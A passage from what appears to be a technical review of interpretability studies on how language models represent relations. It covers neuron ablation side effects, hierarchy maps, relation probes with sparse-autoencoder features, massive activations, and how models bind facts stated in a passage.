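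Improvements also count as off-target effects, although some may be due to chance because the samples are small. With 50 test facts per relation, a model that originally answers 10 correctly shows a 10% improvement if it gets one more right.

The balance between intended and unintended effects depends on how many neurons are turned off. In the smaller model, turning off 50 neurons was enough to reduce accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, and accuracy on instruments fell similarly. Effects on other relations became clear only at about 3,000 to 10,000 neurons, so for these two relations there is a wide range in which the intended effect is large and the side effects are small. Most relations, however, lost much of their own accuracy only at 3,000 or 10,000 neurons, which is about where accuracy on the others began to fall too.

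Occupations are an extreme case, because accuracy was still about 20% after 50,000 neurons were switched off. Switching off 50,000 neurons for company headquarters brought accuracy on every relation close to zero, so a set that large evidently includes neurons that the model needs for much more than headquarters.

Wang and colleagues' transplants look more selective, producing the intended answer 82% to 91% of the time and an answer from the wrong subject at most 8.5% of the time. But these results are hard to compare with Liu and colleagues'. A transplant acts at one token of one prompt, while switching off a neuron affects every token of every prompt. Wang and colleagues also counted only one kind of error, whereas Liu and colleagues tested each set of neurons on eleven other relations.

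Ablating finer components can sometimes separate closely related functions. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers removed a group of features that handles the first letter of a verb. For "break", the model still favoured single letters, including "K", "E" and "A". The removal affected the first letter without destroying information about the others.

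Selecting components on data from a single relation can also make the side effects worse. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) describes searches for attention heads that let a distracting fact in the prompt pull the model towards a wrong answer. Nineteen searches each used one narrow type of relation, such as countries and their capitals, and another used many relations together. The researchers then switched off the selected heads and tested prompts with no distracting fact. Switching off heads from the mixed search left the answers almost unchanged, while switching off heads from the narrow searches caused more damage on average. This may be because a narrow search also selects heads that the model needs to recall the facts of that relation.

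## Hierarchies, synonyms and opposites

The relation "is a kind of" covers more varied pairs than "capital of", which always starts from a country. It links dolphins to mammals, golfers to athletes and information retrieval to computer science, and a single subspace for it would have to work for all of these pairs. Two studies from 2026 looked for general relations like this one in newer models. One fitted linear maps from concepts to their parent categories, and the other trained probes to recognise which relation holds between two words.

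### A map for each level of each hierarchy

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues used five hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Each entry has one parent. For example, Japan's parent is Eastern Asia, and Eastern Asia's parent is Asia. They tested Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, and kept only the pairs that a model got right in a multiple-choice question.

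Sakata and colleagues reused the inverted maps of *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, which give one direction for each answer, here each parent category. They fitted a separate map to each level of each domain, so the step from country to region has a different map from the step from region to continent. They used eight examples to fit each map.

The method calculates each direction from the model's hidden states at the parent's name, so the researchers could test the maps on branches they had left out of the fitting. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

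They also ran a causal test on the model's output, with the same kind of edit as in the earlier study. They exchanged one parent's direction for another's at every layer and counted a success if the new parent became more probable than the old one. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with those of a support vector machine (SVM), were:

| Domain | Accuracy, inverted maps | Accuracy, SVM | Edit success, inverted maps | Edit success, SVM |
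|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

The SVM did worse in every domain even though its training data included part of the test set. The scores are averages over levels, and the trees for places and research topics have an extra level with many more possible parents, which probably lowers accuracy in those two domains.

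The method classifies each level separately, so the chains it predicts can be inconsistent. For example, it placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but predicted Eastern Asia as the region, and it correctly classified dolphins as cetaceans but then predicted "fish".

Edits worked less well in the largest model, Qwen3 14B, where they succeeded for 28% of people and 12% of organisms. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind this model's predictions may not be linear, but their additional results suggest that the prompt was the problem. The main experiments used a multiple-choice question that listed the options. With plain sentences such as "Tiger Woods is a", the same method succeeded for 78% of people and 47% of organisms. With these sentences, though, a cruder method that averages the states of a parent's children did better on places (79% against 71%).

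The study did not test for off-target effects. One successful edit changed the baseball player Hank Aaron into a soccer player, and it may have changed his birthplace too. Another moved the Indian city of Silvassa to Japan. That edit should also change the city's region but not its continent, but the researchers scored only the parent they were editing.

### How small the subspaces are

To estimate how many dimensions the hierarchies need, Sakata and colleagues varied the rank of the inverse. Accuracy and edit success peaked at ranks of about 150 to 250. For the four models, they chose ranks from 128 to 256, each 4% to 5% of the available dimensions.

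These figures are close to the best ranks that similar methods gave for GPT-J and Llama 2 on quite different relations. Perhaps many relations need about 200 directions. But the number could also come from the inversion method, as it may have for the relation between musicians and their instruments, of which there were only six. The organisms also fall into only six top-level groups, and a linear choice among six groups doesn't need 200 directions.

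### Separate subspaces with a similar shape

Sakata and colleagues then applied maps fitted to one domain to another. For example, they would use a map fitted to places to get the directions for "mammal" and "bird". In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs of domains, but edits succeeded much less often, and for some pairs they almost never worked.

A small example shows how a map can classify correctly even when editing with it fails. Suppose the model's output depends only on the first coordinate of the hidden state, and that mammals have the state (5, 3) and birds (−5, 3). A map fitted to organisms gives the directions (1, 0) for mammals and (−1, 0) for birds. A borrowed map gives (0.1, 0.995) and (−0.1, 0.995). The borrowed map still classifies mammals correctly, because the dot product of (5, 3) is about 3.5 with the mammal direction and 2.5 with the bird direction.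 But the edit from mammal to bird is the difference between the two directions, which is (−0.2, 0) instead of (−2, 0), a tenth as strong. It is unknown whether Llama's states behave like this. Sakata and colleagues conclude more generally that the features useful for decoding need not be the ones that affect prediction.

They also compared the directions that the maps read. For two maps A and B, the columns of V_A and V_B hold the r input directions with the largest singular values, and

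overlap = (1/r) × sum of the squared entries of V_AᵀV_B

The overlap is 1 if the two subspaces are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random 160-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would have an overlap of about 160/4,096, or 0.04. The overlap was consistently lower between domains than within a domain, which supports the idea that each domain has its own subspace.

At the same time, the concepts seem to be arranged similarly in each subspace. Plots of the directions show a cluster for each branch, such as Africa or Asia, and within a branch the directions often differ mainly by level in the hierarchy. To compare these arrangements without matching individual concepts, the researchers used persistent homology, which grows a ball around every point and records when the balls merge into clusters or form loops. The average distance between two domains' records was 1.88,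 compared with 4.87 between the records of a domain and a set of nouns from ordinary text.

Both findings can hold at once. In a four-dimensional state, for example, places could use the first two coordinates and organisms the last two. Asia is at (2, 0, 0, 0) and Africa at (−2, 0, 0, 0), and each has two regions, one unit away in either direction along the second coordinate. Mammals are at (0, 0, 2, 0) and birds at (0, 0, −2, 0), with their subgroups placed the same way along the fourth. The two trees have the same shape because all their distances match, but they lie in perpendicular planes, so adding the shift from Africa to Asia to a bird's position does not move it toward the mammals.

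The evidence for a similar shape is the weaker of the two. The hierarchy vectors had passed through a low-rank inverse and had length 1, whereas the ordinary-noun vectors were hidden states taken directly from the model. This processing alone could make the five domains resemble one another. A better baseline would put unrelated words, or children with shuffled parents, through the same steps.

Given these results, the model probably has no single "is a kind of" subspace at the subject's name. The wording can't explain the differences between domains, because the multiple-choice prompt asked for a "higher-level label" in every domain. A map for places probably extracts geographical information and a map for organisms biological information, much as other decoders seem to extract properties of their subjects. The model may still have a shared signal for "is a kind of" at the end of the prompt,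 where Wang and colleagues found signals for other relations, but Sakata and colleagues did not look there. If the subspaces at the subject are separate, an edit to how a model classifies animals might not affect how it classifies places, but correcting "is a kind of" in general would take a separate edit for each domain.

### Recognising the relation between two words

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) gave language models both words of a pair and tested whether the models' hidden states show how the words are related. They studied synonymy (the same meaning), antonymy (opposite meanings), hypernymy (a more general term, as from "dog" to "animal") and hyponymy (a more specific term, as from "dog" to "beagle"). The models were Pythia-70M, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and Llama 3.1 8B.

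From WordNet, a database of English word meanings, the researchers took 1,000 pairs for each relation and 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "The word A relates to B". For every layer, they averaged the hidden states over all tokens in the sentence and trained a linear probe to choose among the five classes. No word appeared in both the training and the test data. Guessing would score 0.20, and the best layer scored:

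| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Hyponymy | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Hypernymy | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Synonymy | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Diera and Scherp report the same order of difficulty in all three models, from antonymy (the easiest) to synonymy (the hardest). Antonymy's place is well supported, but synonymy's is less certain, because it practically ties with hypernymy in Llama's best layers and is easier than hypernymy when averaged over all of Llama's layers (0.72 against 0.66). Part of antonymy's lead may also come from spelling, since many English opposites share a stem, like "happy" and "unhappy".

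The signal does not come from any particular layer. The researchers describe it as concentrated in the middle layers, partly because of a measure they call the centre of mass:

centre of mass = Σ l·a_l / Σ a_l

where a_l is the probe's accuracy at layer l. The centre is near the middle for every relation and model. But it would be exactly in the middle if accuracy were the same at every layer, and the best layer usually beats the average by only a few points. The measure is therefore better evidence of an even spread than of a peak.

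Another test swapped the two words in each pair, which should turn hypernymy into hyponymy and vice versa. In Llama, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for the hypernymy pairs and from 0.89 to 0.65 for the hyponymy pairs. The smaller models showed the same asymmetry. Diera and Scherp take this as a bias in favour of hypernymy. However, the right label for a swapped hyponymy pair is "hypernymy", so the fall to 0.65 means the probe often failed to recognise hypernymy in these pairs. The averaging may also hide some of the direction, because the average of the initial word vectors is the same in either order. It also isn't entirely clear which order counts as hypernymy in the paper. Its examples include "dog" followed by "animal", but its description of the reversal test gives "The word animal relates to dog".

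Sakata and colleagues found that models use separate subspaces for different domains. This may explain the low scores for hypernymy, since a single probe has to find one set of directions for every kind of word, but nobody has tested the connection.

### Adding and removing sparse features

To find out what the probe depends on, Diera and Scherp used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. In their SAEs the set has 32,768 features. If z_j is the strength of feature j and d_j its direction, the hidden state is approximately

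h ≈ Σ z_j d_j + constant

where most of the z_j are zero. The researchers ranked the features for each relation by the size of their weights in a linear probe and set a limit of 327 features, or 1% of the total. They then looked for the smallest number that had at least 90% of the effect of all 327. It was 256 in Llama and 296 in the two smaller models. In the smaller models, then, getting 90% of the effect took about 90% of the features, which suggests that the signal is spread over many features.

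The effect of an intervention was the change in a margin:

margin = score of the target relation − highest score of the other three relations

Suppose a probe gives antonymy a score of 3 and synonymy, the next-highest relation, a score of 1, for a margin of 2. If removing some features lowers the antonymy score to 1.5, the margin falls to 0.5, but the probe still predicts antonymy.

The test of sufficiency added a relation's features to sentences with unrelated words and measured how many more of them the probe then assigned to that relation. The test of necessity set the features to zero in sentences that did contain the relation and counted how often the probe's correct verdict changed. In Llama the results were:

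| Relation | Extra verdicts after adding features | Correct verdicts lost after removal | Standardised change in margin after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.79 | 0.62 | −0.49 |
| Hyponymy | 0.75 | 0.41 | −0.94 |
| Hypernymy | 0.69 | 0.35 | −0.18 |
| Synonymy | 0.66 | 0.24 | −0.35 |

Adding features worked well for both hypernymy and hyponymy, but removing them reduced the margin five times as much for hyponymy as for hypernymy. Diera and Scherp infer that the model represents hypernymy redundantly and hyponymy compactly. Redundancy would explain the pattern because, if a thousand features each push the probe slightly towards hypernymy, adding 256 of them to a neutral sentence can be enough to change the probe's classification, while removing 256 leaves most of them in place.

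The asymmetry nearly disappears in the verdicts themselves, with 35% lost for hypernymy and 41% for hyponymy. The test set has only 200 word pairs per relation, so a gap of six points could be chance. Hyponymy also had more correct verdicts to lose. If the SAE probe was about as accurate as the ordinary probe (0.75 and 0.84), hypernymy lost 47% of its correct verdicts and hyponymy 49%. By this measure, removal affected synonymy less than hypernymy. The claim that hyponymy is compact is also weakened by the experiment's design, which removed the same number of features for every relation. A direct test would measure how few features are enough for each relation.

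The effects of the interventions also depended on the wording. When the researchers replaced the training sentences with "A occurs with B", the average gain from adding features fell from 0.72 to 0.48, but it was 0.70 when the input was just the two words. Removing features had a larger effect with both new formats.

### A changed verdict and a changed answer

All these effects are changes in the output of a probe. Diera and Scherp state this limitation themselves and make no claim about the words the model would produce. It is a serious limitation, because the score that a linear probe gives a relation is just a weighted sum of feature strengths:

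score = constant + Σ w_j z_j

Setting a group of features to zero subtracts exactly their contribution from the score. The researchers chose the features with the largest weights, so a large change is to be expected. Zeroing random features as a control had less than 10% of the effect, but random features mostly have smaller weights. The tests show which features the probe depends on, but they don't involve the model's later layers.

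Later layers may not use these features, since a probe can read information that the rest of the model doesn't use. In that case, removing the features would change the probe's output but not the model's next word. This is a real possibility with neutral sentences such as "The word happy relates to sad", where the model has little need to use the relation. A stronger test would remove the antonymy features while the model completes "The opposite of happy is" and check whether "sad" becomes less probable. Testing isolation would also require checking that the model can still give a synonym for "happy".

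Other work on SAE features has measured the model's answers. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* reports that amplifying groups of features for relations and for concepts made the model give the corresponding counterfactual answers. Amplifying a relation group and a concept group together produced answers that combined both changes. Sakata and colleagues' edits also provide output-level evidence, so their causal claim about hierarchies is stronger than Diera and Scherp's, whatever one thinks of the 200 dimensions.

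### Massive activations and the smaller models

In GPT-2, adding a relation's features gained at most 9% of verdicts, and removing them lost at most 14%. In Pythia-70M, the effects were somewhat larger but unstable. Diera and Scherp conclude that the strength of the effects depends on the model's capacity. But GPT-2 is larger than Pythia-70M, and its probes were more accurate, so capacity can't be the whole explanation.

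The SAEs may be part of the problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies the extremely large values that many models produce in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often the first. These values can make hidden states vary far more along one direction than along all the others combined. In the middle layer, this direction accounts for 82% of the variance in Pythia-70M and 97% in both GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

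An SAE learns to reproduce hidden states with as little error as possible, so it has to reproduce the dominant direction well, but it can do so in many ways. For example, one feature pointing along (1, 0) with a strength of 100 exactly reproduces the state (100, 0). So do two features that point 60 degrees to either side, (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each with a strength of 100, because their sideways parts cancel. A common type of SAE, called TopK, limits only how many features are active, so its training does not favor the single feature. Removing one of the two tilted features leaves (50, −87) or (50, 87), which badly disrupts the model even though the removed feature represents no particular concept.

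Such features therefore look important when researchers rank features by the damage their removal causes. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The dominant direction also inflates the usual measure of quality. If it holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, then

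error outside the dominant direction ≈ total error / (1 − w)

Delisle and Tan's SAE for GPT-2 missed only 0.44% of the total variance, but 14% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Information about word relations could be in the part it missed.

This may explain the weak effects in the smaller models, but that is a conjecture. Delisle and Tan did not study word relations, and their results only partly fit the idea. GPT-2 has a more dominant direction than Pythia-70M and weaker effects, which fits the conjecture. But Llama has the strongest effects, even though its direction is as dominant as GPT-2's. Delisle and Tan's SAEs also missed more of the remaining variance in Llama (26%) than in either smaller model. Llama may be an exception because its massive values occur mainly at the marker that opens a text. Excluding the first position reduces the dominant direction's share of the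 variance from 97% to 3%.

Delisle and Tan's grammar experiment, which measured the model's output, suggests that the problem can matter in GPT-2. They copied the strengths of a few features from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, or the reverse, to switch the model between "is" and "are". An edit counted as a success only if the verb stayed the same when they copied from a sentence in which a different noun had changed. In GPT-2, no edits succeeded with the usual ranking of features, but 34% did after they excluded features aligned with the dominant direction. The success rate was 75% in Pythia-70M and about 30% in Llama, with or without this exclusion.

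But these rankings are based on the damage from removing each feature, while Diera and Scherp ranked features by their weights in a probe. When Delisle and Tan trained probes on SAE features to classify texts by topic or sentiment, correcting for the dominant direction changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. The training method also matters, since SAEs trained with a penalty on the total strength of their features don't have the ranking problem, and OpenAI's published SAEs for GPT-2 largely avoid the hidden error by rescaling each state first.

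Massive activations are a more likely explanation for another of Diera and Scherp's results. They found that the hidden states of two words had a cosine similarity close to 1 in GPT-2 and Llama, whether the words were synonyms, opposites or unrelated. A dominant direction alone would produce this. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, although their second coordinates are opposite. A probe can still tell them apart by giving the first coordinate a weight of zero.

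One could test the conjecture about the smaller models with the existing SAEs by excluding the features aligned with the dominant direction, leaving the first token out of the average, and repeating the sufficiency and necessity tests in GPT-2.

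## Relations stated in the text being read

A model might read the invented passage "Nora was born in Lima and lives in Oslo. Omar was born in Cairo and lives in Quito." To say where Omar lives, it needs a temporary record that links each city to both a person and a relation. If the record linked cities only to people, the answer could be Cairo or Quito, and if it linked them only to relations, the answer could be Oslo or Quito. Researchers call this linking "binding." Here, "representation of a relation" means this temporary record, not the map from a subject to an object or the signal for the question in a prompt.

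The model might record Quito as belonging to person 2 and relation 2, as the fourth fact, or as the city that goes with the words "Omar" and "lives in". All three fit the passage, so experiments on passages with this layout can't show which one the model uses. Of two studies from 2026, one reports a grid with an axis for people and an axis for relations, while the other reports a single count of facts in the order the passage states them.

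### From one direction to a grid

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, studied one relation at a time. They gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven objects in seven boxes and asked what one box contained. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the hidden states at the box's letter in the question. At layer 8, the boxes' states lay along one direction in the order the boxes were mentioned. Moving the first box's state one step along this direction tended to make the model name the second box's object, and moving it two steps tended to make it name the third's, although some steps repeated or skipped an object. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes such order codes, which don't depend on what the items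 are, as a common finding. But because each list contained only one relation, the box experiments couldn't show how a model keeps two facts about the same person apart.

Dai and colleagues (2026) used passages about three people or objects with four relations each. In the city passages, every person was born in one city, lives in another, loves a third and dislikes a fourth. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the facts as short stories, a thousand for each of five domains. The researchers numbered the people and the relations in order of first appearance, and recorded the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B at each answer word, such as the name of a city.

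They then used partial least squares (PLS), a regression method that looks for directions related to the labels. If the rows of H are hidden states and the rows of Y are the pairs of numbers for person and relation, the first step is to find unit vectors w and c that

maximise cov(Hw, Yc)

The method then removes what this direction explains and repeats the search. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state varies between −100 and 100 regardless of whom the sentence is about, while another is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the person. PCA would choose the first coordinate because it varies more, but PLS would choose the second because the first has no covariance with the person's number.

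The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. It came close to 1 with only a few directions and was highest in layers 10 to 20, so most later tests use layer 15. The states formed a rough grid of cells when plotted along the first two directions.

The regression worked almost as well when the researchers numbered the relations 1, 5, 30 and 100, so they conclude that the model encodes the order of the cells rather than exact numbers. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because if the states for each of the four relations form a separate cluster, a linear function of three directions can usually assign the clusters any four numbers, in any order. A fixed but scrambled numbering, such as 3, 1, 4, 2, would have been a useful comparison.

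### Moving states around the grid

To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues changed the hidden states along its two main directions. They used prompts of the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" because a model might answer direct questions by matching words. These prompts never name the relation, so the model has to infer from the passage that Sean lives in Perm and then find the city where Jose lives.

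One experiment shifted the state at an answer word in the passage towards each of 10,000 points spread over the plane, and recorded the model's score for that word as the answer. Each word scored highest in its own region of the plane, and the score fell smoothly with distance. The method itself produces some of this pattern. The shift has length zero when the chosen point is the state's own position, so if any movement in the plane disrupts the model, the score will peak there. The results are therefore clearer evidence that the plane affects the answer than of what its regions represent. In some domains, several regions were missing because the scores of different words overlapped in two dimensions.

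The control with random directions barely affected accuracy, but it is a weak test because random directions hardly overlap with those in which hidden states differ.

Steering gives better evidence because it should produce a particular new answer. In one example, a table comes from a factory in Australia, and a brush was made in China but designed in France. The prompt pairs the table with Australia and asks for the brush's counterpart, which is China. The researchers shifted the state at "Australia" by the average difference between relation 1 and relation 2. Across all five domains, such shifts lowered the original answer's score and raised the score of the next relation's answer. Shifting the person's number, or the state at the last token, had the corresponding effects. The study reports changes in scores, not the share of answers that changed.

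### Relation number, position or meaning

In the published sample stories, each person's birthplace always comes first, then their residence, then the city they love and the city they dislike. "Relation 3" is therefore also the third fact about each person and always means "loves". The three readings lead to different predictions only for passages that arrange the facts differently.

Dai and colleagues tested several. In one set, they kept the first person's facts in order and shuffled those of the other two. For a person called Eric, one shuffled story gives:

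| City | Relation | Relation number | Place among Eric's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | loves | 3 | 1 |
| Boston | lives in | 2 | 2 |
| Portland | born in | 1 | 3 |
| Chicago | dislikes | 4 | 4 |

Regressions fitted to the ordinary stories predicted the numbers in the shuffled ones with an R² of about 0.8, and the reverse worked about as well. Whether this rules out a code based on position depends on how thoroughly the facts were shuffled. Suppose the states encoded the person perfectly but, instead of the relation, encoded each city's position among that person's facts. If the first and third facts were swapped for both later people, as they were for Eric, the R² would be −0.07 for the relation and 1 for the person, an average of 0.47. If only the first two facts were swapped, the average would be 0.87. The study reports a single score for both numbers and doesn't break it down by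 how much the facts were rearranged.

A second set left out some facts about the later people, but this does little to separate the two interpretations. If Eric and the third person keep only relations 1 and 3, a code for a fact's place among a person's facts still predicts the relation with an R² of 0.79. The regressions also carried over well to a third set, in which the stories mention one fact about each object before returning to the first. The model therefore probably doesn't encode a single running count over the whole passage at the answer words. However, the relations stayed in their usual order within each object's facts.

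Steering in the shuffled stories also changed the scores as expected from the relation numbers, which is further evidence against a purely positional code. But none of this evidence separates a relation's number from its meaning. When shuffling moves Dallas to the front, the words just before "Dallas" still describe Eric's fondness for it. The model could place the state according to those words without counting relations.

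Dai and colleagues see signs that the subspace also holds semantic information. In another experiment, the text describes a person who works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. Within the subspace, the states for coach and editor were similar to each other, as were those for guard and student. If the subspace only numbered the jobs from 1 to 4, the editor would be as close to the guard as to the coach. However, the two pairs also differ in sentiment.

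A regression trained on one domain and tested on another can't rely on the relations' meanings, because relation 3 is "loves" for cities and "exported to" for countries. In a shorter version of the paper, Dai and colleagues report scores between 0.45 and 0.8 on these tests. A regression that got every person right and always guessed the average relation would score 0.5, so the lowest scores may reflect little transfer of the relation number. Adding a translation vector between domains raised the score, but the researchers computed a separate vector for each cell, so choosing the right one requires already knowing the person and relation. They acknowledge that the vector may contain information about the indices, which would supply some of the answer.

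Meaning could still explain the results on the shuffled stories, and position could still explain the results on the ordinary stories from new domains. A test of both explanations at once would vary the order of the first person's relations, so that "loves" is relation 1 in some stories and relation 4 in others, and then shuffle the later people separately. Dai and colleagues don't report this test.

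The uncertainty also affects a proposed use of the grid as a monitor. In one example, a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, and the text then describes the person in Singapore as male and the person in Canada as female. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the regression identified the right person from the hidden state at the gender word with an accuracy of 0.94, even when the facts contradicted stereotypes. Asking the model directly had an accuracy of about 0.56 in those cases. But the example gives the two genders in the same order as the two people, so if all the passages have this layout, the regression could identify the right person from position alone.

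### Addresses for facts

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, studied the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, after the model has read both the passage and the question. The main experiments used lists of four short facts, such as what each of four people eats, with new names and foods in every test. The hypothesis is that in the later middle layers, this state has the form

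h = c + a_p + ε

where c depends on the passage, a_p is an "address" for the fact in position p, and ε is a small error. The same four addresses should work for every list. The model would then read the name or food from whatever fact stands at that address.

To estimate the addresses, Zhou asked about each of the four facts in turn and subtracted the average of the four states from each state. Suppose each state is one number, and the states are 11, 12, 14 and 15 for one list and 31, 32, 34 and 35 for another. Subtracting the averages gives −2, −1, 1 and 2 in both cases, so the lists share their addresses although their offsets differ by 20. Averaging these differences over many lists gives a template for each position. Zhou rotated the order of the facts to put every person in every position, so that a template for a position didn't also describe a particular person.

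The difference between two templates can serve as an edit. Adding a₂ − a₁ to the state for a question about the first fact should make the model answer with the second fact of that list. The results for the three main models were:

| Measure | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between questions that the templates explain | 66% | 29% | 49% |
| Edits that produced the intended answer | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
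| Success when using the model's own state for the other question | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |
| Share of a change of question that lies in the address subspace | 69% | 33% | 52% |
| Share in the best three-dimensional subspace | 70% | 41% | 60% |

Random directions of the same length produced the intended answer in at most 0.01% of cases. In a separate test, directions computed from the question alone never produced it, and directions computed from a list of the names produced it in at most 3.9% of cases. The edit therefore depends on the model having read the question together with the facts.

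The address subspace has three dimensions because the list has four facts, and four points can differ in at most three independent directions. The empirical finding is the share of the change between questions that this subspace captures. In Gemma it captures about one third, while a random subspace of the same size captures 0.1%.

Zhou also estimated a separate subspace for each of six relations, including what people eat, what they own and which city they visited. For each pair of relations, Zhou took the direction in one subspace that lies furthest from the other subspace and measured the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine averaged 0.89 in Qwen, 0.78 in Gemma and 0.88 in Llama. Identical subspaces would give 1, while even the best-aligned directions of two random subspaces give only about 0.05. Zhou also tested whether edits add up. The edit from position 1 to 2 plus the edit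 from 2 to 3 nearly matched the edit from 1 to 3, with a cosine of at least 0.97 across all such combinations. Zhou estimated the three edits on separate sets of words, and the cosine fell to −0.09 when the position labels were scrambled.

Subtracting one question's state from another's removes anything the two questions share, and in these lists they share the relation. The remaining difference indicates which fact to read, so the subspace isn't specific to "eats" or "owns".

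### Counting facts, names or tokens

Position in a list can still mean the order of facts, the order of names or the distance in tokens, and Zhou varied these separately. If Alice and Bob eat the apple and Carol eats the pear, Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. For questions about people like Carol, the states were closer to the template for the fact's position than to the one for the name's position in 96% to 99% of cases. Edits chosen by the order of facts succeeded in 65.3% of cases in Qwen, 34.0% in Gemma and 12.1% in Llama. Edits chosen by the order of names never produced the predicted answer. When filler text changed the distance between the facts and the question, the effect of the edits depended more on the count of facts than on the distance in tokens.

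The encoding differs between layers. Right after the first layer, the state depends almost entirely on the name in the question. Later it depends on the fact's position, and near the output it depends on the content of the answer. In a test on Gemma that used a single arrangement of the facts, the edit's success rate fell from 44.3% at one layer to zero at the next.

The account holds less well for longer lists. With eight facts, the later addresses crowd together, and the success rate of Zhou's edits in Qwen fell to 33.7%. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had already found that position becomes unreliable in the middle of a list. They copied the last-token state between prompts in which different mechanisms would give different answers. In the first prompt of one pair, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is about Tim. In the second prompt,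 Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about her. When the state from the second prompt is copied into the first, the model should answer "jam" if the state holds a position, because jam is the second item in the first prompt. It should answer "ale" if the state holds the name Ann, and "pie" if the state points directly at the word "pie".

With twenty groups of items, the models relied mainly on position at the beginning and end of the list. Position explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle, where the name and the direct pointer mattered more. A model combining all three mechanisms matched the language models' output distributions with 95% agreement. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also treats order and the identity of the queried word as separate signals in attention. Models therefore find a fact partly by its order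 of mention, and they rely on order more in short lists.

### Testing the grid against the count

Zhou's most direct test of a person-and-relation grid uses two people who each eat one thing and carry another. In the original layout, both of Alice's facts come before both of Bob's. One rearranged layout has the order Alice eats, Bob carries, Alice carries, Bob eats. Under the grid account, the step from what Alice eats to what she carries is the same in both layouts, from relation 1 to relation 2. Under the counting account, the step is from fact 1 to fact 2 in the original layout but from fact 1 to fact 3 in the rearranged one.

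In Qwen, edits that kept the original step between relations produced the intended answer in 22.6% of the rearranged cases, compared with 61.6% for edits chosen by the new order of facts. In Gemma, the figures were 5.5% and 19.9%. Llama's results were inconclusive, because even its own state for the other question worked in only 11.8% of cases. For changes of person, the gap in Qwen was larger, at 9.0% against 69.7%. But this comparison is not an entirely fair test of the grid, because the other rearranged layout introduces Bob first. That would reverse the numbers Dai and colleagues assign to the two people, so their account also predicts that the original edit will fail there.

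Zhou also tested whether one step along the person axis plus one along the relation axis equals the diagonal step from what Alice eats to what Bob carries, as it would in a perfect grid. The steps needn't add up if the addresses count facts. If the four addresses were 0, 1, 2 and 4 on a line, the two steps from the first fact would be 2 and 1, which sum to 3, but the diagonal step would be 4. In Qwen, the diagonal edit worked in 68.5% of cases and the sum of the two steps in 43.8%. The difference between the diagonal step and the sum pointed partly in the direction the addresses predict, with an average cosine of 0.47, compared with −0.02 for scrambled positions. This direction accounts for only about a fifth of the difference's squared length, so the count of facts doesn't fully describe these states either.

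These results count against a simple grid at the end of a direct question, but they don't refute a grid at the answer words in the passage, which Zhou didn't examine. A model could mark "Quito" with a person and a relation while reading, use those marks to find the right fact, and then represent that fact by its position. The prompts also differ in that "What does Bob eat?" names the relation, while the prompts with Sean and Jose require the model to infer it, which may make a code for relations more useful. Neither study ran both kinds of prompt on the same shuffled passages and measured both tokens, a test that would show whether the accounts conflict.

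The rearranged facts show that an edit can change a model's answers and still be mislabeled. In the original layout, a researcher could reasonably call Zhou's vector "switch from Alice to Bob". The vector is easy to estimate, comes from a small subspace, and changes the answers. But once the facts change places, it mostly fails to make that switch. Random-direction controls don't reveal the mistake, because they show that a subspace matters without showing what it represents. (An edit can also succeed through directions the model doesn't normally use, which is a separate problem.) Mislabeling is easier with very short passages. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models? (2026)* describes a similar edit for passages with just two pairs of items, where any successful change of pair leads to the only other answer. Zhou used four facts to avoid this.

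### Side effects

Neither study tested isolation in the strict sense, which would require making an edit and then asking the model about other facts in the same passage. For example, if an edit moved "Berlin" from Jose's residence cell to his birthplace cell, which "Austin" already occupies, the model might give either city as his birthplace or have no answer for where he lives. Dai and colleagues measured only the scores and accuracy of answers to their relational prompts.

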